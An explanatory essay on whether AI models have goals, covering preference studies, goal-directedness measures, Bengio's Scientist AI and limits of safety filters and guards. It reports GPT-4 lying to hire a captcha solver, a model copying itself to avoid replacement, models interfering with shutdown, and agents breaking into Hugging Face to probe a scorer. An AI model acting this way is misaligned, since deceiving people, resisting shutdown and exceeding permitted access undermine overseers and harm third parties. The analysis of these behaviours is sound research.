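In 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples was twenty questions. A language model that says "I'm thinking of an object" may not have chosen one, though a person normally would have. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. On this account, a chatbot that begs for its life is playing a character who wants to live, and the model can draw on many such characters from novels and films.

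A well-known story about GPT-4 fits this account. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares the transcripts with the version the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences, in which the model, unable to solve a captcha puzzle, went online, hired a human to do it and lied that it had a vision impairment. In the transcripts, the researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human, gave it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it of the job when it lost track. The researchers did not supply the lie, but people with impaired vision often complain about captchas online, so it was a likely thing for Mary Brown to say.

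A chatbot can do harm even if it is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that someone who loses money to a chatbot's deception will take little comfort from hearing that it was only playing a part. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could cause a catastrophe even if it was "just role-playing".

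At this stage the model has a lot of information about motives but no obvious motive of its own. The characters' desires conflict, and the model produces one character rather than another only because the text so far makes that character more likely. This is close to what Hawkins describes, except that the model, unlike a map, can start acting as a character when the text describes one.

### The likes and dislikes of the assistant

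Further training makes one character much more likely than the rest, usually a polite assistant that helps with most requests and declines a few. If the assistant nearly always appears, and nearly always has the same preferences, it matters less that they belong to a character rather than to the model.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out to measure how consistent they are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and many times over, then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance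 of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If x scores 1 point more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. An inconsistent model may prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is called a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 per cent of the time.

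The models had some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. They also found that larger models were less drawn to gaining power by force, which is some evidence against the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

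The scores of different models became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happened because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the preferences came through what Drexler calls the mimicry channel, and a model can acquire preferences that its makers never chose, contrary to Hawkins's claim that a machine will want only what people put into it.

### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

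The questions may have created the preferences they were meant to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when indifference is a permitted answer. This is a serious objection, because a forced choice can make a very slight leaning look like a firm opinion.

Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the answer in words instead of as a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers.

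Newer work has found the same weakness in other settings:

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checks 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. If a choice flips when the options become "x" and "y" instead of "a" and "b", the paper treats it as a response to surface form and not as a preference.
- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that the prompt can switch a preference on or off. When the question was which of two names the model would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet, which is a reasonable way to read the question.
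- *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which translating 18 dilemmas into English changed between two and six of a model's choices. How the models compared with one another stayed much the same.
- *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in models that include Claude Opus 4.8, and advises designers to check a model's judgments against those of real people.

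Two recent papers offer evidence for the other side. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' choices obey six standard rules of rational choice, and broadly supports treating the models as agents with stable preferences. The order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable. Their strength doesn't, but this is visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers tasks to 20 leading models from ten providers and makes them do the ones they choose, rather than only asking what they prefer. The models have similar preferences over questions and over tasks from people's jobs.

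These results conflict less than they appear to. Models probably have a rough order of preference that survives most changes of wording, but many of their choices are between options they rank almost equally, and there the wording can change the answer. Similarly, shelf position may decide which of two brands of biscuit a person picks, but it won't decide between a biscuit and a bar of soap.

### One set of preferences or several

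Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer another explanation for the inconsistencies. A model might have several preference orderings, each consistent in itself, and use a different one each time it answers, rather than having a single ordering plus noise.

Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time, and C-A-B a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Its overall preferences are circular even though none of the three orders is. The same thing can happen when a committee votes, and Chawla, Thompson and Young call their view of a language model a "parliament of thoughts". Their view extends the role-play account. The model was trained on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and the assistant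 may still express the values of several of them.

They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. In one set, the model had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. If a model has a single order of preference with ordinary noise, and it usually picks the first option over the second and the second over the third, it should pick the first over the third at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

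Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many orders each model was effectively using. On the car dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for a group of human respondents. But the estimate was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B when it judged which of two American cities had more people, which is a question of fact and not of values. A high estimate may therefore reflect confusion rather than several sets of values, and Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had several orders. All their models are also small by the standards of 2026, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models.

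A problem with all these measurements is that a model can rank things consistently without desiring any of them. A model that knows the populations of 50 cities perfectly will rank them without contradiction because its beliefs are consistent. A consistent ranking of outcomes might equally be a belief about what a helpful assistant would say it preferred. To show a desire, the model has to act on it. The models that had to carry out the tasks they chose came closer to this, but they acted only because someone had offered them a choice.

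### How hard models try

Developers now train many models further by reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as fixing a program over many steps. The resulting tendency to get the task done might count as a motive. Drexler doubts that it is much of one, because training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used everything it can do:

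goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model can measure blocks well enough to average 17, but it averages 16.4. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over chance divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7. The score measures how fully a model uses its ability, so a less able model can score 1 while a more able one scores lower.

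Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by early 2025. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was slightly wrong, so taking several gave a better estimate. Every model took fewer readings when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built the tower without them, and the tower was not the best one possible.

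Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat, and telling it that the answer didn't matter lowered the score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also scored very high on a task in which one action in five went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

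Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt. They suggest that training may also have taught the models to be brief and to finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. If so, the models that seem to lack motivation may have a second motive that wasn't in the prompt.

Researchers have also looked for the goal inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model as it navigates a grid. From the network's internal activity, the researchers decoded a coarse map of the model's approximate position and the location of its goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. The same network therefore contains both the map and the destination, but the destination still comes from the task, as it does in the road system.

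### Do models try to stay switched on?

A model that had acquired a survival instinct would probably resist being switched off. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in London about a chatbot that "really doesn't want to be shut down." He said it had copied itself to another server when it learned that a new version would replace it.

Quanta Magazine checked this story too, against transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then let it read a company email explaining that its replacement would not share this goal and how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a passage in a document from Anthropic. He also appealed to instrumental convergence,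 arguing that an agent has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

Mitchell replied that people don't work like this. Someone going to fetch a coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop him. That is true, but he also has many other goals, such as staying out of prison, whereas the chatbot was told that nothing else mattered. The test therefore shows a goal given as input leading to self-preservation, as instrumental convergence would predict, but it gives no evidence of a survival instinct. A careless enough prompt could create the same situation.

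Later tests used more ordinary tasks. In 2025 Palisade Research, another testing group, reported that some models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of problems. Other researchers replied that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the instructions clearly put the shutdown first, much of the interference disappeared. Some models still interfered in further tests with clearer wording, so ambiguity may not explain everything. But the drop fits a tendency to finish the task better than a desire to live, which clearer instructions shouldn't remove.

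### A goal that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation that was not planned as a test of motives. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. This explanation is provisional because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and says they are often unreliable.

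Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and many of them recognised that doing so was outside their task. A tendency to get a passing mark by any means explains their behaviour fairly well, whereas a survival instinct or a wish to dominate does not. One would expect training that rewards passing marks to produce such a tendency. If this is right, reinforcement learning can leave a model with a goal that resembles the one its developers intended but leads to different behaviour when a task can't be done honestly.

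The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that behaviour which looks goal-oriented is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". But where a goal came from doesn't settle whether it is a goal. Sheepdogs want to herd, for example, even though that desire was bred into them. One reader also asked whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation and, if they don't, why computation couldn't give rise to desires in a machine.

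It would help to know exactly how training produced the behaviour. Before METR published its findings, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted AI companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind their most serious incidents, and how training and deployment had produced them.

### How to recognise a standing goal

People who argue about whether models have desires often apply very different standards. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, sets a high one. He thinks a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself. He imagines a robot that loses its skills when it doesn't use them and overheats when it does, so it might respond to a request by suggesting that the job wait until tomorrow. A language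 model doesn't face this problem, because its parameters remain intact whatever it says.

Di Paolo's standard may be right for caring about oneself, but it is too strict for deciding whether a machine has a standing goal. The coffee robot does not need to care about anything in his sense to disable its off switch.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello offered a more useful standard in 2025. He describes an agent as a feedback loop that compares the situation with its goal, acts to reduce the difference, and then compares again. Pinker similarly described motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". A thermostat meets this standard, and so does the larva of a sponge, which Chai and Railton describe as swimming towards light and finding a place on the reef to settle. Meeting the standard is therefore not enough to establish a desire in any rich sense, but it does distinguish pursuing an outcome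 from merely naming it as the better one.

Having a standing goal takes more than running in a loop. The goal should persist when the question is reworded, since otherwise it is a product of the wording, and it should be present even when nobody has requested it. Chai and Railton note that, for now, people supply most of the goals that AI agents pursue, while the agents work out the steps.

| Evidence | Survives a change of wording? | Pursued through a feedback loop? | Present without a request? |
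|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices between outcomes | Partly | No, the model only answers | The preference is, but it shows only when someone asks |
| Building with blocks | Mostly | Yes | No, the prompt gives the goal |
| Interfering with a shutdown | Often not | Yes | Unclear |
| The July 2026 incident | Unknown | Yes | Possibly |

None of these clearly meets all the conditions. The incident comes closest, and it suggests how a goal could persist without the stored instruction that the road system needed. A language model can retain nothing from past conversations and still show the same tendency in each new one, because training has built that tendency into its parameters. If the wish for a passing mark is such a tendency, it is a standing goal even though no single agent remembers having it.

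The agents' search for a scorer might also come from an ordinary goal given as input. They were taking a test, and each may have inferred that the point was to pass. Researchers could try to distinguish this from an acquired desire by giving similar agents work that nobody will score, telling them so, and watching whether they still look for a scorer. But the agents would have to believe this, and they may not, because their work has been scored so often before.

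## Attempts to design a predictor that has no goals

If training can leave a language model with a goal nobody intended, engineers could try training a different kind of system. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent agents that worked together "toward goals nobody had specified". He wants to build a machine that understands the world and reports its predictions, but doesn't prefer any outcome. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him on the possibility of "pure knowledge machines" with no self and no goals. This sounds like Hawkins's map, except that Bengio thinks the machine's makers have to keep goals out, mainly by changing how they train it. He doesn't assume that a model of the world will lack goals by nature.

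Bengio and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero started with $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, or $30 million according to TRT World. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, states the principle behind the work: understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out.

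### A world model and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. The world model generates theories, which are sets of causal claims that could explain the data. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory of earlier questions.

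The world model gives more weight to theories that are short and that fit the data:

P(θ | D) ∝ 2^(−L(θ)) · P(D | θ)

Here θ is a theory, D is the data and L(θ) is the theory's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so a theory that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. It wins only if the data favour it by more than that. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

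P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(θ | D) · P(Y | X, θ)

Suppose two equally short theories explain everything known about a new drug equally well. One theory predicts that the drug harms 60 per cent of patients with a certain condition, and the other predicts 2 per cent. The inference machine should average the two predictions and output 31 per cent. An ordinary neural network could learn either theory, because both fit the data, so it might output 2 per cent with high confidence.

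Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. But the network may never consider the right theory. They compare this to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, since a climber can't rule out a higher peak somewhere she hasn't been.

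Byrnes believes hard thinking needs some way of rating thoughts, and searching for theories is hard thinking. Scientist AI does rate theories, but by how well they explain the data, not by the consequences of believing them.

### Which parts of agency it leaves out

Bengio and colleagues say that agency rests on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the things a system is able to do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing one should be enough to prevent the danger, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

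They restrict the system's affordances by allowing it only to give probabilities. Each question also has only one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. They try to remove goal-directedness through training. In their view, a classifier that learns to fit its observations has no goal, whereas one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. For example, the makers of a program that reads scans might give double weight to scans that show a tumour. If a scan has a 40 per cent chance of showing a tumour, the program's best answer under the usual logarithmic score is then 0.8/1.4, or about 57 per cent, which reflects the makers' preference as well as the evidence in the scan.

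They also say that a goal needs a lasting internal state to keep track of it, which is one reason for giving the system no memory between questions. Without that memory, the system couldn't follow a plan across conversations. But a bias in the network's parameters could still push every answer in the same direction, just as the scan-reading program inflates its estimates without remembering any earlier scan.

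### "Someone wrote this" and "this is true"

A language model also starts by learning to predict, but it predicts what people write. Bengio and colleagues agree that this doesn't give the model a goal, though it does teach the model to imitate people who have goals. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, later turning the model into a pleasing assistant amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs.

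Scientist AI would treat a sentence as something to explain. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. A language model learns to produce that sentence in the right context. Scientist AI would record that the society made the claim, and treat the upward acceleration as a separate hypothesis that should get almost no weight given the rest of the data. Users would ask it about the hypothesis. Asking a language model to say only true things is less reliable, because the people it imitates sometimes lie or make mistakes even when asked for the truth.

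Learning facts is difficult for the system because most of its data are claims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone asserts X. They expect facts to explain most of the data, because one fact can account for what many unconnected people wrote in many languages. But a shared mistake can do this too. If every cookbook claims that searing meat seals in the juices, that could be because it does or because cooks believe it does, and someone has to weigh the meat to find out. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that researchers must test, and they admit that a network might have knowledge it never puts into words.

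### How training could bring a goal back

Suppose engineers trained ten predictors, released them all, and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true. This would favour predictors whose forecasts helped cause the events they predicted. If the engineers repeated the process over many generations of predictors, they would strengthen that tendency, even if none of the original ten wanted its forecasts to come true.

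Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant training", in which engineers fix the data in advance and never reward a predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers cause. They can add later events to the data only for a new round of training. This rule seems right, but a company might find it hard to follow, since scrapping a predictor because its honest forecasts upset customers would also break it.

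A network could still end up with something like a goal by accident. The safety case that LawZero published in July 2026 tries to show that this is unlikely. It calls a predictor dangerous if it would raise the chance of some specified harm by too much, even with a safety check on its answers. The central theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal ones. Before training, when the network's parameters are still random, some fraction of each group is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

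The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio had already argued in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals are exponentially rare. The safety case gives the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each, the predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

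Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the number could be very different. A predictor with the single false belief that flattery never hurts anyone might approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred had that belief, R would be at least 0.01, and the theorem would be little reassurance. Training should correct the belief if the data contradict it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

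They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training never points towards dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals that arise within the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. The predictor is also still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They also want to train the predictor from scratch, which would give up the head start that existing language models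 provide. Their short-term plan in 2025 was to adapt an existing model into a safety check for other systems.

LawZero's researchers have also studied existing models. LawZero lists a paper on two kinds of noise that engineers add to networks, one of them typical of training, and on whether a model could use the noise to tell when it is being trained. A model that could tell might behave well only while its developers could still change it.

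### The forecast and the bank

A predictor can change the world without preferring any outcome. If the road system forecasts a traffic jam on the motorway, drivers take another road and the jam may never form. Some forecasts instead come true because they are made, like Byrnes's hypothesis "I will move my arm."

Suppose depositors are nervous about a bank, and everyone trusts a forecaster who publishes the probability that it will fail. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, people withdraw their money and the bank fails 95 per cent of the time. If the forecast is lower, they calm down and it fails 5 per cent of the time. The forecaster can publish 0.95 and be accurate, or publish 0.05 and be accurate. The expected squared errors are

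0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

So a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, although one of them will probably destroy the bank. If something else determines the choice, such as a quirk of the forecaster's training, it also determines what happens to the depositors.

With slightly different numbers, one forecast is more accurate than the other, and it can be the harmful one. An accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If the bank fails 99 per cent of the time after a panic and 10 per cent of the time when people are calm, the expected errors are 0.0099 and 0.09. A predictor that learned from the errors of its published forecasts would have an expected error about nine times smaller if it caused the panic, because a bank run makes the outcome easier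 to predict.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the government rescues the bank if the forecast probability of failure is 0.5 or higher, and ignores it otherwise. The bank fails 10 per cent of the time if rescued and 90 per cent of the time if ignored. Every number the forecaster could publish is then wrong. The closest is 0.5, which is too high by 40 percentage points.

### Remedies and what they cost

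One remedy is to score only answers that nobody reads. A computer could withhold one answer in a hundred at random, wait for the outcome, and train the predictor only on those answers. Suppose the nervous depositors' bank fails 30 per cent of the time when they see no forecast. The best answer is then 0.30, with an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.27 for an answer of 0.05 and 0.63 for an answer of 0.95. The predictor can't improve its score by influencing anyone, because nobody sees the answers that are scored.

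To collect 10,000 scored answers this way, people would have to ask about a million questions and go without the locked answers, even if one contained an urgent warning. The predictor also learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. If someone publishes the 0.30 forecast, depositors calm down and the true chance falls to 0.05. An unread answer can still have effects if people read the answer that another copy of the predictor gave to the same question.

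In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This doesn't require hiding any answers, but the same problem arises once someone publishes the forecast. The forecast is also harder to check, because the imaginary world never happens.

The 2026 safety case instead has the predictor take its own influence into account. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action, and ask for a forecast q that remains correct after people have read it:

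q = Q(the bank fails | do(publish q))

Q is the predictor's estimate, and "do" marks something the system brings about rather than merely observes. In the first bank example, both 0.95 and 0.05 satisfy this equation. Separate software, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

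The scaffold can also refuse to answer. It compares the odds of harm if it releases the forecast with the odds if it stays silent:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the chance of harm after the release and p₀ is the chance without it. If p₀ is 0.30, then publishing 0.95 gives a Δ of about 3.8, while publishing 0.05 lowers the risk, so its Δ counts as 0. With a limit of 1, the scaffold would withhold the first forecast and release the second. This works only if withholding a forecast is safe. Once depositors learn that the system withholds alarming forecasts, they may also be alarmed when it publishes nothing.

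| How the system chooses | What people read | Chance that the bank then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after publication | 0.95 or 0.05 | 95% or 5% |
| Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | 0.30 | 5% |
| Less harmful of the two accurate forecasts | 0.05 | 5% |
| Silence, if it alarms nobody | Nothing | 30% |

The rule that picks 0.05 favours an outcome, so in the broad sense it is a motive. Bengio has moved that motive out of the predictor and into a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes the code should favour, and the choice won't always be as easy as preferring that a bank stay open. In an election, for example, a forecast could help either candidate, and each campaign might call the other candidate's victory harmful.

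### LeCun's objectives and Bengio's predictors

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether a safe machine should have goals. LeCun wants systems driven by explicit objectives with built-in guardrails, while Bengio wants predictors without goals. LeCun had defended objectives with safeguards in the 2019 debate about the coffee robot.

The kind of machine LeCun wants would use its world model to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the ones that best met its objective without breaking its guardrails. A road system built this way might look for the shortest journey from Lyon to Nice and reject any route that passes a school at closing time. The attraction is that engineers can read, debate and change the goal, which they can't do with a tendency hidden in a language model's parameters. The machine can also do the job itself rather than only predict how it would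 go.

In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues say they think it is impossible to write down the exact difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They compare safety rules to laws, in which people with enough at stake find loopholes. They also retell the story, probably invented, of a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails and huge, useless ones when its quota was for weight.

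However, Bengio's scaffold also needs a written rule, because someone has to tell it what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the safety case, and write that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say their definition doesn't have to be that good, because only the safety check uses it and the predictor's training never rewards getting around it.

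LeCun's and Bengio's designs both separate a model of the world from an explicit rule about what matters, and LeCun's world model could be a predictor without goals. In LeCun's design, the rule drives a search for actions, and the search will tend to find the rule's mistakes, as with Byrnes's Judge. In Bengio's, the rule only blocks answers or chooses between a few accurate ones, so a mistake in it may do less damage, but the system also does much less for its owner. If the owner adds a search for actions to Bengio's design, that search will also tend to find the rule's mistakes.

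### Can a separate guard judge a machine?

Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to check other companies' agents, blocking any action it considers too likely to cause harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of arrangement has limits. Its theorems are about filters, programs that decide which requests reach a language model or which of its answers reach the public. The proofs rely on common cryptographic assumptions about which problems take a long time to solve.

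The main theorem assumes that the filter can question the model but can't look inside it, runs much faster than the model, and must let nearly all harmless requests through. Under these conditions, some models can be given harmful requests that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. Another theorem covers filters that check answers. For any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose answers are dangerous by some standard of harm, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

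These results show that no filter of this kind can work for every possible model, but they don't show that filters fail for most models, or for any that a company now sells. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum network.

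In the title, "judgment" means the ability to tell harmful requests and answers from harmless ones, which is a kind of knowledge, not a desire. A filter fails because it can't do the necessary computation in time, and giving it a desire to prevent harm wouldn't help. The theorems therefore don't contradict Hawkins's claim, and they don't show that Scientist AI must have goals or that its predictions will be dishonest.

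The theorems do count against treating Scientist AI as a guaranteed guard. Bengio says that a guard must be at least as capable as the system it watches. The main theorem assumes that the filter is faster than the system, so it doesn't apply to such a guard, but the theorem about answers still does. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone who had such a capable and trustworthy system would still use the untrusted one. One possible reason is that the untrusted system can act, while the guard only predicts what those actions will do. But if the two cost about the same to run, many companies may save money by doing without the guard.

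Ball and colleagues add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, and they take this to imply a need for agency. This seems to show only that somebody has to run an experiment. A guard that represents its uncertainty accurately could block everything it can't assess. By the theorem, it would then also block harmless answers, so its owner has to choose between safety and usefulness.

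### The predictor in a loop

Suppose somebody asks Scientist AI what a competent manager would do next to raise a company's profits, does it, reports the result and asks again. Neither the predictor nor its training has changed, but the company now has a machine manager. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. A short program is enough:

a* = argmaxₐ Q(G | history, do(a))

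The system estimates how likely the goal G would be after each possible action a, then carries out the action with the highest probability. It differs from Karnofsky's tool only in the last step, where it performs the best action instead of displaying it.

An honest predictor doesn't make the loop safe. If the loop controls the coffee robot, the predictor will truthfully report that coffee is more likely if the robot disables its off switch, and the program will pick that action, even though the predictor has no goal of getting coffee. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that the plan neglects the consequences of success and will fail in the same ways as AI agents.

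Bengio has two answers. The technical one is to use a second copy of the predictor as a guard. Before each action, the guard estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the program stops if that probability is too high. Byrnes didn't want an intelligent machine as the Judge because it would need motives of its own. The guard would help with this problem if the predictor really has no goals. It could predict that disabling the switch would prevent people from intervening, and report this, without caring about the coffee or the switch.

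But the loop's search can also find the guard's mistakes, and small risks can add up. Suppose a disaster starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and each of 100 actions raises its log-odds by 0.05. A guard with a limit of 0.1 approves every action. If the increases add together, the log-odds rise by 5 and the probability reaches about 1.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the safety case and say that engineers have to check the risk of the whole sequence or set a budget for it.

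Bengio's other answer, given with colleagues in 2025, is that technical measures alone can't prevent people from misusing the system or turning it into an agent, and that laws, security and international treaties are also necessary. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he repeated the point about misuse in an interview that January, although he had become much more confident that AI without hidden goals is possible. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents. LawZero itself now lists agentic extensions of Scientist AI among its research.
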